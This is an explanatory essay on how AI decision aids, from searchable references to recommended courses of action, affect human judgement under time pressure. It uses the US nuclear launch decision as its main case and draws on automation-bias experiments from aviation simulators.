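# Human judgement and AI decision aids under time pressure: from printed references to recommended courses of action

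## The steps from a printed reference to a recommended action

A decision aid is anything that informs or advises a person who makes the final decision. Airline pilots work through printed emergency checklists, doctors look up doses and read computer alerts, and military staffs prepare courses of action, which are complete options that a commander could order. For a long time, such aids mostly contained material that experts had written in advance. Software can now also answer questions about that material, summarise incoming reports, draft options, list arguments for and against each one and recommend one. Engineers and psychologists have studied for decades how people use automated advice, and their findings matter more now that armed forces and hospitals are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into decisions that people must make within minutes.

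A national leader warned of a nuclear attack faces the extreme case of a decision under time pressure. No US president has had to respond to a confirmed attack, so most of the evidence about decision aids comes from aviation, medicine and ordinary military command. The nuclear case is still useful for describing the kinds of aid, because much of the procedure is public and people already do by hand most of what software might do.

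### A few minutes to decide

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, a power that specialists call sole authority. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president doesn't need anyone's agreement and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. A long-range missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Detecting the attack and sending out an order would take up part of that time, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

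*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructed the sequence for a Russian attack. Bruce Blair was a Princeton researcher who co-founded Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
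| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat, the options and their consequences, and makes a recommendation |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates and may confer with other advisers |
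| 17–20 | The president states a choice and proves his or her identity; the Pentagon sends the order |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

In this sequence the commander's recommendation arrives just as the radars begin to detect anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a warning system that depends on two independent sources that use different physics, such as infrared satellites and radar. A president could therefore hear a proposed response before the radars had confirmed the satellites' warning.

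The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the most senior US officer) and several other advisers join the call if they get on the line in time, and according to Blair they only listen unless the president asks for their views. Blair's 2018 article, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reports that in some exercises and real incidents only the head of Strategic Command was there to advise, and that the briefing can shrink to 30 seconds. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), which draws on interviews with a former head of Strategic Command and a former Pentagon planner, describes more consultation before the president is called. Officials first confer among themselves and bring in increasingly senior people, and they would call the president straight away only in a massive surprise attack.

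Specialists disagree about how hard the process pushes a president towards launching. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who thought it was strongly biased towards launch before the first enemy warhead landed. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) reject the idea that launch is the default. They argue that a president can always wait because the missile submarines on patrol would survive an attack. They also judge an attempt to destroy the US arsenal in one blow to be the least likely of the emergencies they considered. They think a regional war in which an enemy has already used a nuclear weapon is more likely, and it could leave hours or days to decide. A president would therefore probably not face the ten-minute scenario, which is about the hardest test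 one could set a decision aid.

### Who wrote the options

A military aide follows the president everywhere, carrying a book of prepared strike options in a briefcase called the "football". In 1980 Bill Gulley, a former director of the White House Military Office, listed the contents in an account reprinted by the Nuclear Museum: the Black Book of retaliatory options, a book of classified sites, a few pages on emergency broadcasting and a card with authentication codes. The options are secret, but Blair mentions a single page that shows the main ones as a graphic. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Real Story of the “Football” That Follows the President Everywhere*, President Jimmy Carter, a former naval officer who knew he would have only minutes to decide, ordered the war plans drastically simplified. A later military aide compared the result to a diner's breakfast menu.

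With a menu that short, other people have already done most of the choosing. In Knight-Boyle's account, the president first issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more detailed instructions, planners pick targets and match weapons to them, and lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. Planners then keep the options current. If Russia dismantles some of its missile silos, for example, they take those silos off the target list. A president who dislikes every option can ask for a new one. Strategic Command could put together a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but a crisis would not leave time to plan one with hundreds of weapons for entirely new aims.

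Declassified papers show how much this early work can settle. According to the National Security Archive, the first US war plan was a single massive strike, and it became a set of five major options only under the influence of the Kennedy administration. Under the older plan, a president could only approve or reject the strike. The Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018) traces the printed handbook that the military made for the president in 1963. One part was to estimate deaths and industrial damage on each side. General Maxwell Taylor, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted the estimates to take account of a recent war game that had turned out better for the West. The 1964 version had a reorganised section on decisions, which set out what the Joint Chiefs would recommend, what the president would have to decide and which orders would follow.

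The printed book has never been a neutral baseline, because it has contained other people's selections and forecasts, and at one time even their recommendations, all written before anyone knew what attack they would be answering. But its text stays the same during the crisis, specialists have had months to look for mistakes in it, and everyone with a copy can consult the same text.

### Six steps

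Suppose software takes over more and more of the work around the minute-ten briefing. The scene below stays the same, and the president still gives the order at every step. Even so, some critics hold that the risk grows with each step.

1. *Static reference.* The president or the military aide opens the printed book. Planners chose the options and estimated the consequences long ago, and the work that remains (finding the right page, judging whether it fits tonight's attack) falls to people. An adviser with the same book can check that the briefer is describing an option correctly. Nobody can check in ten minutes whether the casualty figures rest on sound assumptions.

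2. *Interactive reference.* The president asks which prepared options avoid cities, and software displays the matching pages word for word. The military aide used to do this. One early account of the football describes pages like comic books, laid out so that any of Kennedy's aides could quickly tell him the casualties for each option. The president can have someone compare the screen with the printed copy. A relevant page that the search failed to find is harder to notice, unless the aide knows the book well.

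3. *Information synthesis.* Software merges satellite, radar and intelligence reports into a short picture of the attack: how many missiles, from where, heading for what, with what confidence. It proposes no action. Warning teams and the staff on the call did this before, and the president can still ask them for the reports underneath. The most useful thing to ask is whether radar and satellites agree, because a single rating of "high confidence" can hide the fact that only one of them has seen anything. If the summary omits a report altogether, the president has no cue to ask about it.

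4. *Option list.* Software drafts courses of action for this particular attack. It might list waiting for the radars, getting bombers off their bases, a limited strike and a large one. That was the job of planners at Strategic Command, with lawyers reviewing their work, and the president can ask both groups whether each option is feasible and lawful. To notice that a good option is missing, somebody has to think of it unaided, and a gap of that kind can steer the choice.

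5. *Option list with pros and cons.* The software now adds arguments. Waiting guards against a false alarm but may cost the missiles in their silos; a limited strike may restore deterrence or may provoke a larger attack. Advisers used to supply these points, and to argue about them. The president can question the facts behind an argument and ask whether anyone on the call would add another. How much each point should count remains the president's own judgement.

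6. *Recommendation.* The software marks one course of action as the one to take. In Blair's sequence the head of Strategic Command already does this, so a president who receives a machine's recommendation is not moving from no advice to some. But the commander can answer for the advice, admit to doubts and say what would change it, and other advisers can object. A president can also compare the software's choice with the commander's. The comparison is worth much less if the commander saw the software's answer first.

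Real products won't fit neatly into these steps. If software sorts a list by estimated chance of success, the top entry works much like a recommendation, even if the designers don't call it one. A search tool that paraphrases the book instead of showing the page is also synthesising.

The president may also never see the software. An analyst might use it to summarise reports, or the commander might read its recommendation and pass it on in his or her own words. Shanahan (2025), a US lieutenant general, worries in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may not know AI has shaped their picture of events. Shanahan wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI (software that produces text or images) contributes to assessments that support nuclear courses of action. AI could even affect the printed book. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, expects most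 of the current modernisation to replace analogue equipment with digital, but names nuclear planning systems among the likely exceptions where AI could be introduced.

The clearest public example of an existing system is Pathfinder, which performs information synthesis. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, say it combines data from more than 300 sensors for the US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the US Air Force was leading work on a decision-support tool for the president, which they discuss mainly as a way to display the situation. For military command in general, Mishra and Reiner expect systems that generate and evaluate several courses of action in seconds. Shanahan, writing in the same month, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate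 AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Part of the disagreement is probably over the definition of AI, since Mishra and Reiner include the older rule-based software in missile warning.

### Stages and levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, proposed a ten-level scale for how much of a decision a computer takes over. In its best-known wording, the computer gives no help at level 1, offers a full set of alternatives at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it. By level 10 it decides and acts without regard to anyone. The option lists above fall at levels 2 and 3, and the recommendation at level 4. The scale does little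 to distinguish a search tool from a machine-written summary, because neither proposes a decision.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, dealt with that gap. They split a task into four stages and let each one have its own level of automation, from low to high:

- acquiring information, as when a satellite registers a launch or a search tool fetches a page;
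- analysing information, which includes combining reports and predicting where missiles will land;
- selecting a decision from among the alternatives;
- acting, which here means sending and carrying out the order.

An interactive reference automates part of acquiring information, and an information synthesis automates analyzing it. Option lists, with or without pros and cons, automate part of selecting an action, and a recommendation automates more of it. None of the six steps automates carrying out the action. The printed book fits the model awkwardly because it automates nothing, yet its authors did some of the selecting years in advance.

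Two systems can therefore look equally automated but work quite differently. One might combine data from hundreds of sensors and offer no options, while another recommends a strike based on reports that officers type in by hand. The distinction is also useful in experiments, because a researcher can hold the information constant and change only whether the aid proposes an action.

Chambers and colleagues use a similar division for nuclear decisions: assessing the situation, developing and evaluating courses of action, and directing the force. They add that leaders would not go through these steps in a fixed order. People go back and forth between what is happening and what they could do about it, and do so more when they have time. Software that presents a summary, then options, then a choice on successive screens may discourage people from returning to earlier steps, but this needs to be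 tested by experiment.

### Reliance and its errors

Reliance is the extent to which a person's decision follows the aid. Over-reliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Experimenters can identify both because they know the correct answer, but a president has to decide without knowing it.

A sensible policy can still lead to some over-reliance. Suppose an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a person working alone would be right in 70. If the person always follows the aid, they over-rely on it in ten cases but make 20 fewer mistakes than they would alone. To do better, they would need some way to tell which ten answers are wrong, so it matters a great deal what they can still check and how long checking takes.

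Automation bias, a narrower idea, is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information and weighing of it. Shanahan describes it more loosely as over-trust in machines and expects it above all in a crisis, when time is short and the facts are ambiguous. Psychologists distinguish two errors it can produce. An error of commission is acting on a wrong cue, as when a president believes a summary that reports an attack although a radar crew reports an empty sky. An error of omission is missing something because the aid did not flag it, as when warning software does not flag an unusual track and the officer on duty never checks another screen that shows it. A mistake made with an aid is not automation bias if no other source was available in the time the person had.

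Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one saw or gave. It can make an officer rely too little or too much on the aid. An officer who has already made an estimate may keep it when better advice arrives, while one who sees the software's figure first may adjust it too little.

For numerical estimates, researchers often measure reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

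Suppose an officer estimates that 20 missiles are on their way, sees the aid's figure of 60, and settles on 30. The officer has moved 10 out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they split the difference, and 1 means they adopted it in full. The weight does not measure accuracy. If 24 missiles were really coming, moving from 20 to 30 made the officer's estimate worse. The measure also requires a first estimate, which people do not always form when the advice is already on the screen. It does not suit choices between separate courses of action, so for those researchers usually count how often people switch to the recommended option, or how often they accept it when it is wrong.

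"Time pressure" is a loose term as well. It can mean a deadline, too many tasks at once, or stress. The president in the running case has all three: about seven minutes to deliberate, a security team that may be hurrying him or her to a bunker or an aircraft during the call, and the knowledge of what is at stake. In other settings, they don't always occur together. A nurse with six patients may have no fixed deadline for any of them, and a leader with two days to answer a nuclear strike would still be under stress. Laboratory studies mostly use a countdown, which is easy to impose, but their results may not hold for a person who is overloaded or afraid.

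## The argument that each step adds risk, and the replies to it

Hardly anyone proposes letting a computer launch nuclear weapons, and few people object to a faster search of the option book. The disagreement is over the steps in between, and over what happens when armed forces take them one after another. The case that each step adds risk has five premises:

1. Each step moves part of the judgement from the person to the tool.
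2. The person becomes less able to notice the tool's errors.
3. Time pressure makes those errors harder still to notice.
4. People compare each step with the one before it, and at every step they can truthfully say that a human decides.
5. An aid that does better on average may not do better in a rare crisis.

If all five hold, a leader with a very capable aid could be more likely to make a catastrophic mistake than one with the printed book, even though no upgrade looked reckless when it was approved.

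No single author seems to have made the whole argument, so this version combines claims from several. Annett and Giordano, in *Losing the Loop*, come closest. They describe military AI changing from an analytic tool into something that increasingly directs its users, and try to locate the points at which it constrains or displaces human judgement. Journalists have reported a looser version. Al-Sibai, in *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War*, reports that specialists fear a "slippery slope" that ends either with a machine that can launch by itself or with leaders who rely on it so heavily that they launch on its instructions. The five premises concern only the second ending.

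### Moving judgement to the tool

In January 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held a debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in its nuclear command systems. In the transcript, *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argues that bringing AI into nuclear decisions means handing judgement over to it, even if a human stays in the loop. His example is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 while its operators were nominally in control.

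Each step hands over a different judgement: first which pages are relevant, then which reports matter, then which options the president considers, and finally how to weigh the arguments. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, think policymakers have neglected this. They call it a "flawed presumption" that software preserves human judgement as long as it shapes the use of force without carrying it out.

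One possible defence is to have machines make predictions and people make judgements. James Johnson, a strategic studies lecturer at the University of Aberdeen, doubts this division would last. In a piece for CSIS, he expects biased thinking, bureaucratic inertia and the pressure to move before a rival to blur it into a continuum. An example from a supporter of AI shows how that could happen. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* describes a commander who must respond to a Chinese nuclear strike without making the war worse. The commander uses a model to calculate which strike option would most likely end the conflict and which would most likely provoke a full-scale nuclear response, and treats the results as one input to the decision. Both calculations are predictions, but if a staff officer ranks the options by them, the commander has a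 recommendation.

One reply is that presidents have never done all the judging themselves. Planners chose the options in the book, and the head of Strategic Command already recommends one. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, says in the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* that people don't ask often enough what did the job before the AI, and how well. Software that makes many errors may still be better than the tired people it replaces.

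Sarah Mineiro, a space and defence specialist who argued for the motion at CSIS, made a similar argument. She would allow AI almost anywhere in the system except in releasing weapons automatically, because a person would still make the decision and be accountable for it. When the moderator asked whether one could always trace who was responsible if AI had contributed to the leader's picture of events and something went wrong, Mineiro said no.

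I think the reply is right that moving judgement to a tool adds no risk if the tool's judgements are better than those of the people who used to make them. But it then matters whether anyone can tell when the tool's judgements are worse.

### Noticing the tool's errors

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security, imagines a fully automated chain in which software interprets satellite and radar readings and then tells the national leader, with great confidence, what to do. The leader makes the decision, which satisfies a rule that a human must be in the loop. But the leader knows nothing about the attack except what the system has provided, and so has no independent way to check the recommendation. Lin adds that people tend to defer to computers anyway. In a talk later that year, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial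 Intelligence*, Lin asked what "in the loop" would mean if the president's only information came from screens driven by GPT, OpenAI's family of language models.

Using software both to summarise reports and to recommend an action is riskier than using it for either alone, because the combination removes two checks. If software only summarised the reports, the president would still have to ask advisers what to do, and their questions might expose a gap in the summary. If it only recommended an action, officers would still have to read the reports and type them in, and they could object that the advice didn't fit the facts.

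Lin also uses a false alarm from 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational US warning computer. A realistic tape contains the data that sensors would produce in a real attack, so an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the exercise for an attack. Exposing the mistake required information from outside the data stream. A person who saw only the same data would have been fooled too, so the example mainly supports keeping independent sources of information.

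Asking the software for explanations is of limited help. A member of the CSIS audience asked Scharre whether AI that could explain its decisions would change his mind. He replied that a language model can already give reasons, but that these may not be what produced its answer, and that the same is true of people. He thought a real view into a model's workings would be a "gamechanger" but was a long way off. A list of pros and cons could therefore contain only sound arguments and still not show why the software had left out a better option.

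Fluent language may add to the problem. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, study AI advice on whether to go to war in cases where human leaders would remain the "final arbiters". They worry that leaders will mistake a chatbot's output for the product of careful, even ethical, deliberation and defer to it more than to an ordinary computer.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) gives the best reason to think that such deference will fade. Horowitz divides the life of a technology into three periods. In the automation bias period, people overestimate the technology and stop looking for errors. Accidents and disappointments then produce a trust gap, in which the technology improves but people trust it too little. With enough knowledge and experience, people reach a calibrated period, in which their expectations match the technology's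 performance. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found a similar pattern across individuals. People who knew nothing about AI tended to avoid it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and those who knew more judged it better.

But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that people who use AI frequently can stop monitoring it closely and hesitate to override it. Horowitz himself says in the interview that an algorithm that is right nine times out of ten is harder to challenge than one that is no better than a coin flip. He suggests that a little undeserved distrust of algorithms might be useful in detecting missile attacks.

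Seeing the tool fail is probably the part of experience that matters. Warning officers could see this in exercises where instructors plant errors. A president, who has many other duties and may attend few exercises, would see it much less often. Horowitz also offers his three periods as a theory, and says that nobody yet has the evidence to settle how AI will affect nuclear stability.

### Whether faster analysis leaves more time

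Several authors expect deadlines to make errors harder to catch. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that people under time pressure struggle to verify an aid's recommendations independently. Shanahan says that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the whole flow of intelligence.

Mineiro argues, by contrast, that software which classifies the launch and works out the flight paths sooner would leave more of the missiles' flight time for thinking. Horowitz agrees that faster detection could free up time, and adds that people in a hurry depend on quick, intuitive judgements, while a few more minutes might let them reason more deliberately. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, makes the same case in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast. Vaddi would also consider letting AI recommend options, for example by showing that other strikes had already destroyed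 a target.

Instant analysis would save at most three minutes, the time in Blair's timeline between the first satellite detection and the warning teams' assessment. If the later steps also began three minutes earlier, the president would have ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven, which is a large improvement. But ground radars still couldn't detect the missiles before minute ten, so all the extra time would come before they could confirm the attack. Software might also shorten the calls and briefings that follow the assessment. Lin is less hopeful, and lists warning and attack assessment among the areas where AI would bring only marginal benefits, because physics constrains them.

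Scharre called buying time "an admirable goal" but doubted that it would be so simple in practice. If an adviser tells the president that an algorithm predicts an attack, the president has to decide whether to believe the algorithm as well as how to respond, and the first decision would take up some of the minutes saved. A time saving is more plausible for a summary that people can quickly compare with the raw reports than for a recommendation whose basis they would have to reconstruct.

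The deadline depends partly on a country's weapons. A country has a secure second-strike capability if it could absorb an attack and still retaliate. When rivals all have one, none feels pressure to strike first in a crisis. Specialists call this strategic stability. Horowitz argues that countries confident in their second strike have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI, since they can retaliate however fast an attack comes. Countries without that confidence may fear that an enemy using AI could destroy their leadership before it could order retaliation. They would have more reason to automate, to launch on warning or to let local commanders launch. This is why Horowitz worries more about North Korea than about the United States.

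AI could also weaken that confidence. Horowitz considers whether better surveillance will expose missile submarines and mobile launchers, but thinks tracking and destroying them all at once would remain very difficult. Lin adds that a country that gave up its vulnerable silo-based missiles would no longer need to launch on warning. That would reduce the danger from a false alarm, whether a person or a machine raised it.

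### Small steps and the same reassurance

Suppose a military office has software that lists options, and a contractor offers a version that also recommends one. Testers will compare it with the current version and are unlikely to compare it with the printed book, which may be several versions back. If someone asks whether a human still decides, the answer will be yes, as it was for every earlier version. Governments have publicly committed to human control, but this question cannot show how much has changed, because the answer is the same at every step.

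Lin gives an institutional reason why this could happen. He says much of AI ought to be managed as a matter of policy but is more likely to enter through individual programmes, whose managers assess the costs and benefits of their own projects. Shanahan wants studies of the cumulative effect for much the same reason, since individually modest uses might together justify a prohibition.

In the last minutes of the CSIS debate, Scharre called it sensible to use computer vision to identify and locate a mobile missile launcher. He then imagined "the next step", a system that predicts a surprise attack, and called that a terrible application. Both systems might use the same satellite images and show a warning on the same screen. But an analyst can check whether a vehicle is a launcher, whereas a prediction of attack depends on political context and on data that nobody has.

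That example also supports the main objection, that people can recognise a bad step in advance and refuse to take it. Scharre distinguished finding launchers from predicting attacks. Mineiro, despite her broad opening position, said she did not want AI helping to generate the nuclear response, and that AI became less appropriate closer to a decision to strike. By the end, neither was defending a machine-written list of options for the president.

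There is some evidence that officials have become more cautious. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy at the White House, recalls on ChinaTalk that when he proposed a commitment against AI making nuclear decisions in 2021, defence officials wondered why anyone would do such a thing. Within five years, specialists were constantly discussing the risk. But armies can also be too slow to adopt good technology. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked.

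So one step does not inevitably lead to the next. The premise is more persuasive as a warning about how organisations test software. A fairly simple remedy is to compare each new version with the printed book as well as with its predecessor, and to include cases in which the software is wrong.

### Average accuracy and the rare crisis

A little arithmetic shows why those cases matter. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the aid is wrong, *a* the person's error rate when the aid is right, and *f* the person's error rate when it is wrong. Then:

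error rate with the aid = (1 − *e*)*a* + *ef*

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that people working alone make the wrong decision 10% of the time. With the aid, they err 3% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If the aid is wrong 5% of the time, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 5.9%. The aid therefore prevents roughly four mistakes in every hundred decisions.

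If the same aid is wrong half the time in an unfamiliar crisis, and people trust it as much as before, the error rate becomes 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 60%, or 31.5%, about three times the rate without the aid. The aid raises the error rate once it is wrong more than (10 − 3) ÷ (60 − 3), or about 12%, of the time.

If one decision in a thousand were a crisis of this kind, the overall error rate would rise only from 5.85% to 5.88%, so the problem would be hard to see in average performance. Over those thousand decisions, the aid would prevent about 41 routine mistakes and add about a fifth of a mistake in the crisis. It would therefore do more good than harm unless the crisis mistake were more than about 190 times as bad as a routine one. A crisis mistake in a hospital or a supply depot might well fall below that threshold, but a mistaken nuclear launch is clearly above it.

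The same formula shows how a series of sensible upgrades could go wrong. In this table, which also uses invented numbers, each step makes people more accurate when the aid is right but less likely to notice its errors.

| Aid | Person's error rate when the aid is right | Person's error rate when it is wrong | Overall error, aid wrong 5% of the time | Overall error, aid wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
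| None | – | – | 10% | 10% |
| Information synthesis | 6% | 30% | 7.2% | 18% |
| Option list | 4.5% | 45% | 6.5% | 24.8% |
| Recommendation | 3% | 60% | 5.9% | 31.5% |

Testers who saw only routine cases would approve every upgrade, even as the error rate in a crisis kept rising. Experiments can test whether real aids follow this pattern, and they have measured how often people follow wrong advice.

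The example is unfair to the aid in assuming that people working alone would still be wrong only 10% of the time in the crisis, since an unfamiliar situation confuses people too. If their unaided error rate rose to 40%, an aid that was wrong half the time would still help, because the error rate with the aid would be 31.5%. Horowitz makes this point about training. Nobody has a collection of real nuclear attacks to train a warning algorithm on, but human warning officers also have to learn from simulations.

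Better checking would also change the result. With the original 10% unaided error rate and an aid that was wrong half the time, people would do as well with the aid as without it if they erred in 17% of the cases where it was wrong, instead of 60%. Calibration in Horowitz's sense might not lead to better checking. Someone who correctly believed that the aid was right 95% of the time overall would be well calibrated, but would still trust it far too much in the crisis.

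### Can AI handle the unfamiliar?

How often an aid would be wrong in a crisis depends on how well it handles situations unlike its training data. In January 2025 Scharre said that AI systems were "terrible at adapting to novelty" and effectively blind outside their training data. He contrasted nuclear war with landing an aircraft, which is much the same task in peace and war, and with driving, where companies could improve their cars on real roads, though with some accidents.

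Scharre was describing the systems of early 2025, and he said in the same debate that the technology was moving very quickly. His claim about novelty therefore needs checking against each new generation of models.

A narrower version of the claim is that nobody can test an aid on real nuclear crises, however good the models are. A president cannot try out a strike the way a car company can try out new software and see whether accidents fall. Even after a strike, it might be impossible to say whether waiting would have been better.

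The difficulty varies by step. Horowitz is relatively confident about training an algorithm to detect a missile launch, because a launch is a distinct physical event. Predicting how an enemy will respond to a limited strike is harder. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that some uncertainty about what an enemy will do can never be eliminated, and that data on human behaviour are particularly hard to use well. Software that compares courses of action has to predict what people will do, while an information synthesis can mostly keep to physical events.

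### Lin's six conditions

Lin offers a way to sort uses of AI by risk without assuming that every step up the scale is worse. He names six conditions, each of which makes a use less risky, and in the November 2025 talk he applied them to the main functions of nuclear command. These are his provisional ratings for three of them:

| Condition | Monitoring the situation | Planning | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
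| The stakes are relatively low | No | Yes | No |
| Businesses are doing something similar | Yes | Yes | Yes, but |
| A person has adequate time to review the output | Yes | Yes | No |
| People can judge the output against known facts | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Operators can separate the AI from the rest of the system | Depends | Sometimes | No |
| Safeguards can limit the worst consequences of failure | Depends | Yes | No |

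Lin's example of a low-risk use is predicting when a part will fail so that a crew can replace it. He puts recommended courses of action at the high-risk end, because a mistake could have far-reaching consequences and people have no clear standard for judging the advice. He doesn't combine the checklist answers into a score, since the conditions measure different things, and he describes the checklist as the start of a discussion.

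Some of the ratings are debatable. People have time to review most of the output from everyday monitoring, but in Blair's timeline the warning teams have about three minutes. The low rating for the stakes of planning also seems wrong, because planners settle so much in advance for a president who will have no time to ask for anything else. But planning does allow months to find mistakes. If software drafted a set of options for the next edition of the printed book, planners and lawyers could review it line by line. If the same software produced the same list at minute ten, the president might have time to read it only once.

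## Experiments comparing information with recommendations

Experiments that change only the aid can show what a recommendation adds, provided that some of the aid's answers are wrong. An aid that is always right will look better the more closely people follow it. The experiments that meet both conditions are mostly small and come from aviation, medicine and simulated control rooms.

### An engine fire on paper and on screen

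Two often-quoted figures about automation bias come from an engine fire in a flight simulator. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the usual version, in which 75% of pilots shut down an engine that was not on fire when an electronic checklist wrongly advised them to. Only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

These figures come from *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), a five-page conference paper that compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones. The data came from a NASA simulation that Degani and Palmer (1991) had already used in *Electronic checklists* to study how automation affects a crew's performance. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge every item they completed. The other sensed the state of the aircraft and ticked off the items automatically.

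Twelve two-pilot crews from one airline took part, four with each type of checklist, so the 75% and the 25% almost certainly mean three crews and one crew. If the checklist made no difference, and four of these eight crews would have made the mistake whichever one they used, at least three of the four would be in the automatic group about 24% of the time by luck. The result is suggestive, but anyone who reads "75% of pilots" will probably imagine a much bigger experiment.

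Mosier later described the scenario in a book chapter. Birds have gathered near the runway, and as the aircraft climbs, the fire handle for the left engine lights up briefly. An engine-fire message appears and the checklist for the left engine opens automatically, which includes shutting it down. But the gauges show the left engine recovering and the right one deteriorating fast, and the electronic aids display nothing about the right engine. A crew that follows the checklist is left with the worse engine. The software reacted to a real warning sign but missed a bigger problem, which is a more realistic failure than naming an engine at random.

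Mosier and colleagues concluded that an automatic checklist discourages crews from gathering information, because crews read the aircraft's state from the checklist instead of the instruments. The researchers said the same of crews who carried out the steps from memory. Evidently, a well-drilled routine can have some of the effects that people blame on software.

Electronic checklists also prevent many mistakes. With paper, a pilot can skip an item after an interruption, lose their place or open the wrong list. *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* (Myers, 2016) cites an unpublished simulator study by Boeing, which makes electronic checklists, where errors fell by 46% compared with paper. It also describes a comparison in which 20 Boeing 747 crew members looked up information and calculated aircraft performance. They gave about 30% more correct answers with the electronic version than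 with paper, and took half the time. This comes close to testing the change from a static reference to an interactive one. It suggests that a president looking for the options that avoid cities would do better with a search tool than by leafing through the book.

Pilots' accounts of how they treat warnings are a poor guide to what they do. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a later series of simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

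### What an aid gains and loses

A larger experiment shows both sides of the account. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students carried out simplified flying tasks. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half also had an automated monitor, which announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the monitor sometimes was not.

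There were 100 events. The monitor was right about 88 of them, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

| What the monitor did | Correct responses with the monitor | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction (88 events) | 94% | 82% |
| Stayed silent (6 events) | 59% | 97% |
| Gave a wrong instruction (6 events) | 35% | nearly 100% |
| All 100 events | 89% | 84% |

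The percentages come from Skitka's average scores, and the unaided figure for the third row follows from the totals. Students who had the monitor missed 41% of events plainly visible on the gauges when it gave no alert, and followed it 65% of the time when it was wrong. Overall, they still did better than the unaided group, by five events in a hundred.

These measured scores can replace the invented numbers in the error formula. The monitor was silent or wrong in 12% of events. If the students had kept behaving the same way, its advantage would have disappeared once that share reached about 20%. This figure is rough because any response to a silent event counted as noticing it, which made those events easier to score on than ordinary ones. But by this estimate, a modest drop in the monitor's reliability would have turned it from a useful aid into a harmful one.

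The students underestimated the monitor's reliability. On average they thought it gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Horowitz suggested that a little undeserved distrust of algorithms might be useful in detecting missile attacks. These students had that distrust and still followed the monitor when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. Their beliefs about its overall reliability seem to have had little effect on whether they looked at the gauges at a particular moment.

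Skitka's participants were undergraduates earning course credit. They had nothing at stake, and a joystick task needed their constant attention. Professionals might check more carefully. The experiment also can't separate the effect of information from the effect of a recommendation, because the monitor always supplied both together.

### A description of the problem or an instruction

A simulator study of aircraft icing provides a better test. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane can both make an aircraft stall, but they require roughly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make things worse. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots one of two displays. The status display showed only the kind of icing, while the command display also showed how to respond.

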